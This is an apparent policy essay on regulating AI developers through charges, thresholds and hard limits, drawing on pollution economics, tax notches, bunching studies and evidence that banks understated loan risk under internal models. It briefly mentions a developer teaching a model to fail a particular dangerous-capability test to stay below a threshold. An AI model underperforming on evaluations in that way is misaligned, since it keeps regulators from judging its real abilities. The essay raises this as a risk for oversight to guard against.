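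Roberts and Spence proposed a compromise in 1976, which *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control under Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington, 2010) describes and tests. The regulator issues tradable licences. A firm pays a penalty for each tonne it emits above what its licences allow and receives a smaller subsidy for each tonne below. The licences guard against very high pollution, the subsidy rewards firms that can cut pollution cheaply, and the penalty lets firms pay instead of making ruinously expensive cuts. For the single factory above, a required cut of 100 tonnes with a $116 penalty for each tonne short and an $84 subsidy for each tonne extra reproduces the ideal result, because only two cost levels are possible.

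Kennedy and colleagues simulated 30,000 pairs of firms. A flat tax raised the total cost to society above the ideal by 0.71% on average and 12.2% in the worst case. The figures were 0.30% and 2.7% for a charge that rises steadily with pollution, and 0.21% and 5.0% for the two-step licence scheme. These gaps are small partly because marginal cost in the simulation rises much faster than marginal harm, and a flat tax already does well under that condition. With a dangerous technology, marginal harm could easily rise much faster than marginal cost.

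The steps in stepped charges are in the price of the next tonne, like income tax brackets, so a firm that goes one tonne past a step pays only slightly more in total. Tiers of AI safeguards are still notches, even if each jump is smaller than under a single all-or-nothing gate. The results for stepped charges therefore don't support AI rules with several tiers.

### The case against notches

Slemrod (2013), in *Buenas notches*, reviews notches in tax systems, which are thresholds where the tax owed jumps, and concludes that they make society worse off unless they save administrative costs or are easier for people to notice and understand. A corrective charge is usually meant to make a firm pay for each additional bit of harm it causes. A notch charges far too much for the harm added at one point and nothing for harm added elsewhere. For example, the American tax on cars with high fuel consumption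 rises by an average of about $800 when a car's rating falls by a tenth of a mile per gallon past certain thresholds, although the harm from the extra fuel is tiny.

Slemrod distinguishes notches in a quantity, such as income, from notches in a characteristic, such as whether a vehicle counts as a car. AI thresholds are notches in a characteristic. Such lines usually depend on several features that are hard to measure, and firms can design products to fall on the favourable side. When Indonesia taxed motorcycles lightly, manufacturers produced a three-wheeled one with benches for up to eight passengers. Redesign can reduce the danger, as when a developer removes dangerous biology data from training to stay below a threshold, but teaching the model to fail a particular test does not.

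The exceptions Slemrod allows probably matter for AI. A regulator or journalist can check whether a developer has installed a classifier more easily than whether it is exercising the right amount of caution. Weitzman made a similar point in a footnote on mines, where inspectors can't measure how much pollutant seeps into the ground but can see whether the operator has adopted a given technology. Some decisions are also nearly all-or-nothing by nature, such as publishing a model's weights, which the developer can't take back.

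*Tax Evasion, Efficiency, and Bunching in the Presence of Enforcement Notches* (Hungerman, 2021) gives a counterexample to the general verdict. In its model, the tax authority checks incomes up to a certain level and tolerates evasion above it. People who earn more report exactly that level, so their tax no longer depends on what they really earn and stops discouraging them from working. The tax can therefore be more efficient when more people report that level. This result doesn't carry over to safety rules, because a government can raise the lost revenue some other way, while a developer that evades a threshold leaves out the safeguards the rule was meant to secure.

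### Limits when the developer learns first

In the pollution models, the regulator knows the harm, at least on average. The developer of a new technology may learn of its harm before the regulator does, by building the technology. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) study this case in *Robust Technology Regulation* and conclude in favour of a hard limit.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the regulator and developer start with the same view of the odds. The developer chooses how far to take the research, which it can't undo, and privately learns along the way. With the same beliefs, the developer wants to go further than the regulator, for example because others would bear part of the harm. The regulator can make payments depend on how far the research has gone, but not on whether the technology turns out to be harmful. It also has no idea what the developer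 will learn or how quickly, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best guaranteed result across every possible pattern of learning.

That rule is a fixed fee for taking part, no further charge on research up to a level *L\**, and a prohibition beyond it:

$$L^* = \arg\max_l \big[U(l) - U(0) + V(l)\big], \qquad \text{fee} = U(L^*) - U(0)$$

U(l) and V(l) are the developer's and the regulator's expected payoffs from stopping at level *l*, given what both believe at the start. The fee takes all the profit the developer would expect if it learned nothing.

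The proof starts from the fact that no rule can guarantee more than the best result available when the developer learns nothing, since that case is possible. Under this rule, learning can only help. If the developer becomes pessimistic and stops early, the more cautious regulator also prefers stopping. Otherwise, the developer stops at *L\**, as planned. With a charge on each step of research, early stopping could hurt the regulator, because the charge could make a developer stop when both would benefit from continuing.

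The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose the next stage of development is worth $10 billion if the technology is safe and does $1,000 billion of harm if it isn't, and the developer would bear a tenth of that harm. The developer will go ahead if it thinks the chance of harm is below about 9%, but the regulator would want that chance below 1%. In the worst case under a steady tax on research, the developer at first learns nothing, and then each stage that passes without a disaster leaves it just confident enough to continue. The regulator's losses can then grow without bound. This is plausible for technologies whose harms come as rare disasters, because even an unsafe one can go a long time without a disaster.

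The result also holds if the regulator doesn't know the developer's payoffs or the developer chooses how much to spend on learning. But it depends a good deal on judging rules by their worst case. A regulator with reasonable guesses about how developers learn could probably do better on average. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that a charge that becomes steep enough at *L\** would stop the developer just as well. The model therefore supports a very strong deterrent at some point, which need not be discontinuous.

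It is also a limit on something the regulator can see, such as the computing power used in training. When Koh and Sanguanmoo let the regulator learn too, the best limit changes over time, but only as the regulator's own beliefs change. A gate that opens when the developer reports that its model is safe is a different rule, which this result does not support.

### When the firm supplies the measurement

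Suppose a charge costs a firm $1 million for each point of reported risk, and a firm that understates its risk by *x* points faces an expected penalty of $0.25*x*² million, since larger understatements are easier to catch. Every firm then understates its risk by 2 points, whatever its true risk, and a regulator that knows this can add the 2 points back. If the charge is replaced with a gate that costs a firm $16 million if it reports risk above a set limit, firms up to 8 points over the limit report risk just below it, and all other firms report honestly.

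The regulator can correct for this too, with a safety margin of 8 points. A firm above the original line would then have to understate its risk by more than 8 points to escape, which isn't worth it. So misreporting doesn't automatically favour the charge, though neither correction is easy in practice, because the regulator has to know how much firms have to gain and how likely it is to catch them.

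Glaeser and Shleifer argued in 2001 that coarse regulation can work better than sophisticated regulation when the authorities struggle to enforce it. For example, an inspector can easily see whether a shop is open on a Sunday, but not how much it sold. Behn and colleagues apply the argument to banks. Before banks used internal models, regulators sorted loans into broad categories with a flat charge in each, which distorted lending but left banks little to manipulate. Internal models would be better if banks reported honestly, but the German loan data suggest that they didn't.

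In a related result, Goel and Thakor (2015) conclude that coarse credit ratings can be more honest than fine ones when the people involved have reasons to manipulate them. Crawford and Sobel's (1982) standard model of unverifiable messages illustrates the logic. Suppose risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a developer always wants the regulator to treat its model as 10 points safer than it is. If the developer could report any number, it would understate its risk, and the regulator would stop believing it. But suppose it can report only "below 70" or "above 70", which the regulator treats as risks of 35 and 85. A developer at 72 would like to be treated as a 62, which is closer to 85 than to 35, so it truthfully reports "above 70". With this much bias, no scheme with three or more categories can be honest.

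This supports using a small number of tiers, but only if the developer dislikes being treated as much safer than it is, perhaps because it fears an accident or a scandal. If the developer would always prefer fewer obligations, nothing it says is credible without some outside check, regardless of the number of categories.

For banks, the outside check is the supervisor's review of the model. In Colliard's *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (2019), a bank chooses among risk models and a supervisor can audit the choice at a cost. The supervisor does best by making capital requirements less sensitive to measured risk than they would be if audits were free. Similarly, in the shading example, halving the charge to $500,000 a point halves the shading to 1 point but also weakens the incentive to reduce real risk.

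Audits can also discourage firms from gathering information about their own risks. In *Regulating a Model* (2019), Leitner and Yilmaz analyze a bank that can produce several models and show the regulator only some of them. Monitoring can uncover the others, but a bank that expects monitoring produces less information. Similarly, an AI developer that must disclose every dangerous-capability test may run fewer of them. Requiring a minimum set of tests would limit this effect, but can't easily cover exploratory work that might reveal something nobody had thought to test for.

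### Letting the bank name its own loss

In the mid-1990s, Kupiec and O'Brien, economists at the US Federal Reserve, proposed a precommitment approach, in which a bank names the largest trading loss it expects over the next quarter and holds that much capital. If it loses more, it pays a penalty. The penalty gives the bank a reason to get its estimate right, so the regulator doesn't need to approve a model.

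A larger penalty makes the bank more cautious. If capital costs the bank *k* per dollar for the quarter, and the penalty is *r* for each dollar of loss beyond the commitment, the bank minimises its expected cost by choosing a commitment that losses will exceed with probability *k*/*r*. At the 7% annual cost gap between equity and other funding used earlier, *k* is 1.75 cents. A penalty of $1.75 per dollar then leads the bank to name a loss it expects to exceed in 1 quarter out of 100. Reducing that to 1 quarter in 1,000 requires a penalty of $17.50 per dollar.

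The bank faces these penalties just after it has lost a lot of money. A bank close to failure has little left for the regulator to take, so it may as well report a low figure and gamble. In the end, regulators relied on banks' value at risk (VaR) models for trading instead.

The approach could suit parts of AI safety where failures are frequent and visible. A developer might state how often attackers will get past its classifiers and pay if outside testers get past them more often. It would work badly for catastrophes, because they are so rare that an understated risk could go undetected for years. If a developer puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000 and the truth is 1 in 1,000, there is a 99% chance that ten years will pass without one. By contrast, a bank's forecast of its 1-in-100 daily loss is tested on about 250 trading days a year.

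### Harm that the firm can't pay for or undo

If a developer with $50 billion in assets releases a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion. If the developer pays only after a disaster, it can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected payment is $50 million and it has only 5% of the incentive it should have to reduce the risk. Charging the developer the expected harm in advance solves this problem, since it can afford $1 billion. But someone has to estimate the probability. If the developer does, it can save $500 million by reporting 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, and no later event is likely to prove it wrong.

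So payment after the fact needs no risk estimate, but it fails when the firm can't pay. Charging in advance avoids that problem but relies on the estimate. Combining the two helps somewhat. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that payments tied to outcomes reduce the conflict between developer and regulator but don't remove it when there is a cap on what the developer can lose. For banks, Blum's *Why 'Basel II' May Need a Leverage Ratio Restriction* (2008) recommends a minimum amount of capital that doesn't depend on reported risk. This reduces what a bank can save by understating its risk and gives the supervisor something to take away if it catches the bank doing so. An AI developer could hold a reserve for the same purpose, but no reserve would cover the worst outcomes.

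Irreversible harm raises a further problem, because many of the arguments for charges assume that mistakes can be corrected. Kaplow and Shavell point out that a regulator can watch how firms respond to a tax and adjust it. That is a reasonable approach to sulphur dioxide, but adjusting a tax cannot reverse the spread of a technique or undo a disaster.

Waiting for better information also has a value that a charge may not reflect. Suppose the technology described earlier, worth $10 billion if safe and costing $1,000 billion if not, has a 0.5% chance of causing harm. Releasing it now is worth about $5 billion to society on average. If a year's delay costs a tenth of the benefit but allows a test that shows whether the technology is safe, waiting is worth about $9 billion. A developer with no rivals would also wait if it faced a $5 billion charge now and no charge after a clean test. But if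 waiting would mean losing more than about half of the $10 billion to competitors, the developer would pay the charge and release the technology now.

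## Studies of how banks report risk when capital follows the number

Many large European banks have worked since 2007 under a capital charge that depends on their own risk estimates. If banks underreport risk under such a charge, their estimates should be a little too low across much of the loan book, rather than clustered near a threshold, because a slightly lower estimate saves some capital almost anywhere. The pattern should be strongest where the saving is greatest or the bank needs it most. Four groups of economists have looked for it in supervisory records and banks' accounts, and each found at least part of it.

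### Two estimates for one German company

When Germany adopted internal models in 2007, 45 of the 1,603 banks that Behn and colleagues study applied to use them. These were the largest banks and made about half of the loans in the data. They had to switch one portfolio at a time, typically over five years, because supervisors approved the models for each portfolio separately. Until a portfolio was switched, its corporate loans kept a fixed risk weight, but the bank still reported a probability of default (PD) for the borrowers in it. So the same bank was reporting PDs that determined its capital for only some of its portfolios.

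A company that borrowed from two of these banks might be in an approved portfolio at one and a portfolio awaiting approval at the other. Both banks were estimating the same thing, because German loan contracts usually put a company in default on all its loans if it defaults on one. For the same company in the same year, the PD was 22% to 29% lower in portfolios where it determined the capital charge. At the median PD of 0.38%, raising the PD enough to close a gap of that size would increase the charge from 5.19% of an unsecured loan to between 5.85% and 6.09%, a rise of roughly 12.5% to 17.5%.

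Behn and colleagues also compare the PDs with actual defaults, using data on loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. In approved portfolios, the average PD was 1.8%, but 2.6% of loans defaulted within a year. In waiting portfolios, the average PD was 2.6%, and 2.2% of loans defaulted. Banks also charged more interest in approved portfolios, 8.8% against 7.9% on average, and they charged more even when the borrower was the same company. Behn and colleagues take this as a sign that banks knew about the extra risk. However, they had to infer the interest rates from other data and could do so for only a small part of the sample, and a bank can have other reasons to charge a company more.

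### Where the shortfall was largest

To estimate the total effect, Behn and colleagues replaced the reported PDs in the capital formula with actual default rates. By this calculation, the banks needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of their approved portfolios, 76% more than the rules had required. The table divides the loans in those portfolios into four equal groups by reported PD.

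| Reported PD | Actual default rate as a multiple of reported PD | Capital per €100 at reported PD | Capital per €100 at actual default rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The group with the lowest PDs accounts for €24.4 billion of the shortfall. Required capital rises fastest with PD for these loans, so if shading is equally easy to detect at every PD level, a bank that wants to reduce its capital requirement should do most of its shading on them.

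Some of this pattern would appear even without shading, though. Sorting loans by reported PD puts companies whose risk a bank accidentally underestimated into the lowest group, which makes defaults in that group look surprisingly frequent. A cleaner test ranks companies with loans in both kinds of portfolio by the average PD their banks reported at the start. The gap between approved and waiting portfolios was still larger for safer companies, but only by about 6.8% for a company a quarter of the way up the ranking compared with one three quarters of the way up.

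The €34.7 billion also includes errors regardless of their cause. The same-company gap is better evidence about incentives because it isolates the part of the error associated with the capital rule. It also implies a smaller shortfall. Even on very safe loans, correcting a PD that is 29% too low raises the charge by less than a quarter.

Banks short of capital had more to gain from a low PD, since their alternatives were to raise new capital or lend less. In approved portfolios, Behn and colleagues find that banks with less capital gave a company a lower PD than better-capitalized banks gave the same company in the same year. At banks with capital ratios above 16.7%, PDs were, if anything, too high. Banks that earned more of their income from sources other than interest also reported higher PDs, as one would expect if capital for loans mattered less to them.

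### New loans rather than old ratings

Banks don't seem to have produced these low PDs by editing the ratings of existing customers. After a bank moved the portfolio containing a customer's loans to an internal model, the customer's PD didn't change significantly at the next reassessment.

The errors were larger on new loans. Behn and colleagues compared loans made in the 12 months before the reform with loans made in the 12 months after it, in portfolios that used internal models. PDs on the later loans fell short of actual default rates by about 0.8 percentage points more than PDs on the earlier ones in 2009, and by about 1 point more in 2010. They found no such difference in waiting portfolios, which makes it less likely that 2007 was just a bad year to lend.

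This makes sense given what supervisors could see. A bank could not alter an approved model without permission, and a supervisor would probably notice if PDs across a portfolio fell just after approval. But a PD depends partly on judgement, for example about the quality of a company's management. If a loan officer leaves out a worry about a new borrower, the supervisor has no earlier figure to compare with the result. Behn and colleagues say explicitly that they are not alleging outright fraud. They think the models performed worse because banks had new reasons to use their discretion in one direction.

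Loans under the advanced variant of the rules, which gives banks more discretion, had lower risk weights and higher losses than loans under the basic variant. This fits the interpretation, but the differences are usually not statistically significant in the strictest comparisons.

The reform also led banks that adopted internal models to increase their lending by about 9% relative to other banks, and the increase was larger for companies with low PDs. Regulators wanted banks to favour safer borrowers, but these were also the borrowers whose risk the banks understated most.

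### Several banks, one American loan

In the United States, banks often share a large corporate loan, and each reports its own PD for the borrower to supervisors. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compare each bank's PD with the median PD for the same loan in the same quarter. Their sample has 15 very large banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013.

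The lowest-reporting bank averaged 25% below the median and the highest 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower PDs, by about 0.07 points for each percentage point less in their capital ratio. Over whole portfolios, the gap between weakly and strongly capitalised banks reached about 1 percentage point. The 2014 paper estimates that this could change risk-weighted assets by as much as a third, while Plosser and Santos's slides on the same research say it could reduce them by up to 20%.

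The link with capital was stronger for larger loans and for private companies, where banks have more room for judgement. It was also stronger for riskier borrowers. This finding and the German result seem to conflict, but they could both be true because Plosser and Santos measure the bias in percentage points, whereas Behn and colleagues mainly measure it as a proportion of the PD. Capital rises more slowly with PD for risky borrowers, so a bank has to cut their PD by more percentage points to save the same capital.

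PDs from low-capital banks also explained less of the variation in the interest rates those banks charged, as if the banks had set rates using information they left out of the PDs. This part of the analysis uses data from only eight banks.

Plosser and Santos don't need to wait for defaults, but without default data they can show only that some banks report lower PDs than others, not that any bank's PDs are below the true probability of default. On average, only 2.4 banks reported a PD for each loan, so the median was often the midpoint between two banks' PDs. Some banks were also still in a trial period, when their PDs did not yet determine their capital.

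### Trading losses and whole balance sheets

A trading desk's value at risk (VaR) can be checked against its actual profit or loss every working day. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counts how often banks lost more than their VaR, using 497 quarterly observations from 16 American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. Losses should exceed a 1-in-100-day VaR about 0.63 times a quarter, however risky the trading, because VaR should rise with the risk.

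The actual average was 0.54, but it varied from 0.09 in 2002–2006 to 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. In calm years, the banks overstated their trading risk. But when a bank's equity ratio fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its VaR 1.17 more times in the following quarter, after controlling for lasting differences between banks and shocks that hit all of them.

The effect was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, at banks with large trading operations, and after a bank's share price had done badly. VaR also followed past market volatility less closely at banks with low equity. Begley and colleagues suggest that these banks may have used their freedom in choosing volatility assumptions to lower their VaR.

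*The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights* (Mariathasan and Merrouche, 2013) examines the whole balance sheets of 115 banks in 21 countries from 2004 to 2010. All of the banks gained approval for internal models between 2007 and 2010. After approval, risk-weighted assets fell from an average of 51.5% of total assets to 48.6%. For the average bank, this raises the capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without adding any capital.

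That fall doesn't prove underreporting, because the Basel Committee wanted banks that adopted internal models to face somewhat lower requirements, and a better model may correctly produce lower risk estimates for some loans than the old weights implied. Mariathasan and Merrouche therefore examine which banks had the largest falls. They were mainly weakly capitalised banks and those in countries where supervisors had many internal-model banks to oversee. Falls were smaller where external auditing was stricter.

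They also look at banks that later failed or needed rescue. Before the trouble, reported risk rose at banks using standard weights but fell at weakly capitalised banks using internal models. All this is suggestive, but I find it less convincing than the loan-level comparisons.

When Mariathasan and Merrouche control for the kinds of loan each bank held, their sample falls to 148 observations, and the average effect is statistically significant only if they drop the controls for individual years. The effect still holds among weakly capitalised banks.

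### Innocent explanations

Safe companies default so rarely that an honest bank can easily get their PDs wrong. If a bank has 200 borrowers with a true PD of 0.1%, there is a 37% chance that none of them defaults in five years. A bank with a short history and few defaults could therefore underestimate risk without meaning to, which may explain part of the €34.7 billion. Such honest errors don't explain the same-company gap well, because German banks started with the portfolios for which they had the most data. Behn and colleagues confirm that the models in approved portfolios were better at telling which companies would default, yet it was those portfolios whose PDs were too low.

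The financial crisis is another possible explanation, since it made many models look bad. But two banks lending to the same company faced the same economy, and PDs in the approved portfolios were too low in every year from 2008 to 2012, including the recovery. Plosser and Santos avoid the problem by not using defaults. The trading study is more exposed to it, because the banks least prepared for the crisis may have both lost equity and been repeatedly surprised by the markets without intending to underreport. Begley and colleagues address this with a further test around a step in the penalty for failed forecasts, and its results also point to incentives.

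Banks also differ in method. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues link differences between banks' PDs for the same loan to their credit models and private information as well as their incentives. Differences in method alone don't explain why a bank's PDs would fall when it runs short of capital. Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time and found that its PDs fell relative to other banks' when its capital ratio fell. A constant difference in optimism or risk tolerance between banks can't explain this result, but a change in a bank's outlook that happened to coincide with its loss of capital could.

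The winner's curse is probably the hardest innocent explanation to exclude. Suppose several banks honestly estimate a company's PD, some too high and some too low. The bank with the lowest estimate is likely to offer the best terms and win the loan, so the PDs on banks' books end up too low on average. This would fit the German finding that the errors were larger on new loans. Behn and colleagues reply that banks charged relatively high interest on these loans, which is odd if they thought the borrowers were unusually safe.

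Either way, the banks held too little capital. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because a heavier penalty can deter banks from deliberately understating risk but won't do much about errors they don't know they are making.

### The supervisors' review and the output floor

The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, launched a review of their internal models in 2016. It carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019 and made more than 5,000 findings, about a third of which it considered material. The ECB (2021) reported that its corrections raised risk-weighted assets by 12%, or about €275 billion, for the models it investigated. That increase adds about €22 billion to the capital banks need under the basic 8% requirement. Banks could continue to use their models, sometimes with conditions.

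The 12% is far below the 76% in the German study, but the two figures measure different things. The ECB checked whether models complied with the rules, and its review covered trading models as well as loan models, several years after the German data end. Its figure shows how much banks had to correct, whether or not the error was deliberate.

The Basel Committee limited how much capital a model could save. When it proposed restrictions in March 2016, Thomas Hoenig of the US deposit insurer said the internal-model approach was "usually gamed pretty easily", according to Risk.net's *Basel plans modelling curb for billions in credit RWAs*. The final package, agreed in 2017, includes the 72.5% output floor.

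Suppose a bank would have $100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the regulators' own weights. With the floor, it must count at least $72.5 billion, whatever its models produce. If its models produce $90 billion, the bank gains from lowering its PDs until it reaches $72.5 billion. If they produce $60 billion, it gains nothing from lowering its PDs further. But it also gets no capital relief for replacing a risky borrower with a safer one that has the same regulatory weight, and that relief was the main attraction of internal models.

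EU law raises the floor in steps, from 50% in 2025 to 55% in 2026 and eventually 72.5% in 2030, and some types of loan get easier treatment for longer. The UK's timetable starts on 1 January 2027 and also reaches 72.5% in 2030.

US banking agencies issued new proposals in March 2026 and withdrew their 2023 plan, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The new proposals were still not final in July. Large American banks already have to meet their minimum capital ratios under the standard weights as well as under their own models, so a low PD can't reduce their capital requirement below the standard one.

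### What the bank evidence can show about AI

The German study compares a charge that follows the bank's estimate with a fixed charge that doesn't depend on it. None of the four studies compares a charge with a gate, so they don't show which leads to more underreporting. They do suggest that estimates become less accurate once an obligation depends on them, even when each estimate matters very little. Small biases could add up in the same way within a single AI evaluation if the developer's choices about attempts, computing and prompts are each defensible but all push the result in the same direction.

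A bank's thousands of PDs also leave a record that others can check, but counting defaults is not enough. Suppose a bank has 10,000 loans with a reported PD of 0.8% and a true PD of 1%. If defaults were independent, the bank would expect 80 a year and get about 100, give or take 10, so a supervisor might notice within a few years. But companies tend to default together in recessions. With the correlation in the Basel formula, the yearly default rate varies by about 1.5 percentage points, more than seven times the 0.2-point understatement.

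Real default rates probably vary less than the formula assumes, but it can still take many years to detect a modest bias from one bank's record. Comparing many banks in the same year removes much of this variation, because they all face the same economy. German supervisors assessed models one at a time, which may partly explain why they missed a pattern that Behn and colleagues found by pooling 45 banks.

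Outcomes will rarely show whether an AI developer's judgment about a dangerous capability was right, but some of the comparisons in the bank studies don't depend on outcomes. An outside tester could evaluate the same model as the developer, just as several banks rate the same borrower. Researchers could also compare a developer's safety assessments with what it tells customers about the same model's abilities, as the German study compares PDs with interest rates.

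One disagreement would prove little, since two honest testers can easily get different results. A consistent pattern would be more informative. If the developer and the outside tester were equally likely to report the lower score, the chance of the developer's score being lower in all of ten independent comparisons would be about one in a thousand.

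## What happens at sharp cut-offs in banking, tax and car rules

If a rule makes obligations jump at one value of a number that people or firms can control, many of them should end up just on the better side of that value. Tax records provide millions of observations for testing this. There is less evidence from banks, but in one case the whole sequence of events later became public.

### How economists measure bunching

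Bunching is an excess of firms or people just on the favourable side of a notch. Measuring it requires an estimate of how many would be there without the notch. Researchers usually sort everyone into narrow bins, by income for example, and fit a smooth curve to the counts in the bins away from the notch. The bunching is the actual count just on the favourable side minus the count the curve predicts there.

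Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 taxpayers in every bin around a cut-off, but the records show 3,000 in the last bin below it and 600 in the first bin above it. The bunching is the extra 2,000 people below the cut-off. Just above an income tax notch, people could take home more by earning less, so nobody who understood the rule and could adjust would stay there. Since 600 of the expected 1,000 are still there, about 60% of people didn't respond, even though they would have been better off. Dividing 2,000 by the remaining 40% gives 5,000, a rough estimate of the bunching if nothing had held people back.

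The method assumes that the distribution would be smooth without the notch. This assumption can fail at round numbers, where legislators often put cut-offs, because people tend to report round numbers anyway. The method also needs many observations, so nobody could use it on the few AI models that come near a capability threshold each year.

### Income tax in Pakistan

Pakistan's income tax applied a single rate to a person's whole income, and the rate rose at each bracket, so the tax owed jumped at each threshold. The schedule for the self-employed had 13 of these jumps, or notches, and the one for wage earners had 20. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied about a million tax returns a year from 2006 to 2008.

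Above 300,000 rupees, the tax rate on all of a self-employed person's income rose from 5% to 7.5%. Someone who earned exactly 300,000 kept 285,000. One more rupee of income added 7,500 rupees of tax, and the person had to earn about 308,100 to keep 285,000 again.

The self-employed bunched below every notch, and more heavily below larger ones. At most of the notches Kleven and Waseem measured closely, the excess was about 1.6 to 4.4 times the height of the income distribution expected without a notch. These figures leave out the almost 60% of the self-employed who reported income in even thousands. When Kleven and Waseem included them, they used round numbers without a notch, such as 250,000, to estimate how much of the bunching was due to rounding. The bunching was then slightly smaller but still clear.

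Even so, between 50% and 80% of the self-employed people who could have gained by moving just below a notch stayed above it. People who had filed tax returns before made this mistake less often, so it was probably due in part to ignorance that lessens with experience.

After allowing for this inertia, Kleven and Waseem estimate that the notches could move the incomes of the self-employed by 5% to 15%. This very large response came from the shape of the tax schedule, not from an unusual sensitivity to tax. The same data imply that if an ordinary tax rise let the self-employed keep 10% less of each extra rupee, they would reduce their income by only about 0.5% to 3%.

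Wage earners bunched much less. Their excess was 50% to 80% of the height of the curve, and about 90% of those who could have gained by moving stayed where they were. Employers reported wages to the tax authority, which made them hard to understate. About two thirds of the bunching appeared in those employer reports, which suggests most of it was a real change in earnings and not evasion.

In 2008 the government let wage earners choose between the old type of tax schedule, with higher cut-offs, and one that applied a higher rate only to income above a cut-off. Economists call this second kind of cut-off a kink, because the tax on the next rupee jumps there but the total bill doesn't. The bunching disappeared at the old notches, except for a little at 500,000 rupees, below which people could still avoid filing a return. This supports the assumption that the distribution is smooth when there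 is no notch. The new kinks produced little or no bunching, even though the tax rates above them ran from 20% to 60%.

That is the closest these studies come to testing what happens when a graduated obligation replaces a gate, and the result favours the graduated version. But the new system was confusing. About a fifth of those who should have used the new option worked out their tax under the old one, and some who did respond treated the kinks as notches. A bank or an AI developer with a legal department would understand its incentives better, so it might respond more to a kink than these taxpayers did.

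Pakistan also had a notch based on the source of people's income. Anyone who got at least half of their income from self-employment paid the higher self-employed rates on all of it. Many people reported a share just under half, but the number missing from above the line was much larger than the excess just below it. Kleven and Waseem think some people ended up well below the line because they couldn't control their share precisely. Counting only the people just below a notch can therefore understate the response to it. Some people also clustered at exactly 50%, which counted as self-employment. They may have split their income evenly on the form, or they may have tried to use the rule and misread it.

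### Carmakers and fuel ratings

Carmakers can target a cut-off more precisely than shopkeepers can, because they know the rule years ahead and can adjust a car's tyres, gearing or weight until it gets the rating they want.

The American "gas guzzler" tax is zero for a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or more and $1,000 for one rated at 22.4. It then rises in steps to $7,700 for the least efficient cars. The fuel-economy label that dealers must display also creates cut-offs because it rounds to a whole number, so 29.5 miles per gallon appears as 30 and 29.4 appears as 29. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that manufacturers precisely manipulate their ratings at both kinds of cut-off so that their cars just qualify for a lower tax or a higher label.

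Over 150,000 miles, a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon uses about 30 fewer gallons than one rated at 22.4. That fuel is worth about $90 at $3 a gallon, but the improvement saves the carmaker a $1,000 tax. Improving the same car from 22.5 to 23.5 would save almost ten times as much fuel but would not reduce the tax further.

### Cut-offs that people ignore

Many notches produce no detectable bunching. Bosch, Jongen and colleagues (2019), in *Non-bunching at kinks and notches in cash transfers in the Netherlands*, studied every Dutch household from 2007 to 2014. Families can lose benefits when their income or wealth passes a limit, but they typically found no statistically significant bunching around these limits. This held across household types and for both employees and the self-employed.

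This may be partly because the housing benefit depends on the total income of everyone living at the address, which no single person controls. People may also not know the rules. Bosch and colleagues cite an estimate that 18% of the households entitled to the benefit don't claim it.

British employees were almost as unresponsive. Until 1999, an employee whose pay reached a lower limit owed social security contributions on all of it, including the part below the limit. At times this cost the employee up to 9% of earnings and the employer up to another 10.45%. Fewer than a quarter of the employees who could have gained by staying below the limit did so. Nearly all of them were part-time workers, who can more easily change their hours. Full-time workers on similar pay hardly bunched. The self-employed and people who ran their own companies bunched strongly, even at kinks, where they had less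 to gain.

The size of the reward poorly predicts how much people respond. Whether they control the measured quantity and know that the cut-off exists seems to matter more. In Pakistan and Britain, people who decided and reported their own income responded strongly, while those whose employers did both mostly didn't. The Dutch self-employed are an exception, perhaps because of how the benefits work.

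An AI developer usually runs its own tests, so it is more like the self-employed taxpayer or the carmaker than the employee. But these comparisons show only that it could respond strongly to a threshold, because the developer may also care about the danger the threshold guards against, while few taxpayers have a comparable reason to want a higher tax bill.

### The backtest of a trading model

Bank rules also contain notches, including one meant to catch banks that underestimate their trading risk. The Basel Committee's current standard, *Internal models approach*, bases the multiplier on trading capital on the number of exceptions, which are days when a bank loses more than its 1-in-100-day value at risk (VaR). An accurate model should produce an average of 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days.

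The table shows the multiplier and the capital it implies for a bank whose model produces a risk measure of $1 billion. The current standard bases that measure on the average loss on very bad days and uses VaR only for the test. The last two columns show how likely each result is, first if the model is accurate and losses exceed the VaR on 1% of days, then if they exceed it on 2%.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Capital | Accurate model | Exceptions twice as frequent |
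| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 4 (green zone) | 1.50 | $1.50 billion | 89% | 44% |
| 5 (amber zone) | 1.70 | $1.70 billion | 6.7% | 18% |
| 6 | 1.76 | $1.76 billion | 2.7% | 15% |
| 7 | 1.83 | $1.83 billion | 1.0% | 11% |
| 8 | 1.88 | $1.88 billion | 0.3% | 7% |
| 9 | 1.92 | $1.92 billion | 0.1% | 4% |
| 10 or more (red zone) | 2.00 | $2.00 billion | 0.03% | 3% |

The step from four exceptions to five is by far the largest. It raises this bank's capital requirement by $200 million, which costs about $14 million a year at the 7-point gap used earlier between the cost of equity and the cost of other funding. A bank with four exceptions in October therefore has a good reason to take less risk or report a higher VaR until the oldest exception drops out of the 12-month count. At that point in the year, the notch encourages this bank to overstate its risk, while the capital charge encourages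 it to understate it.

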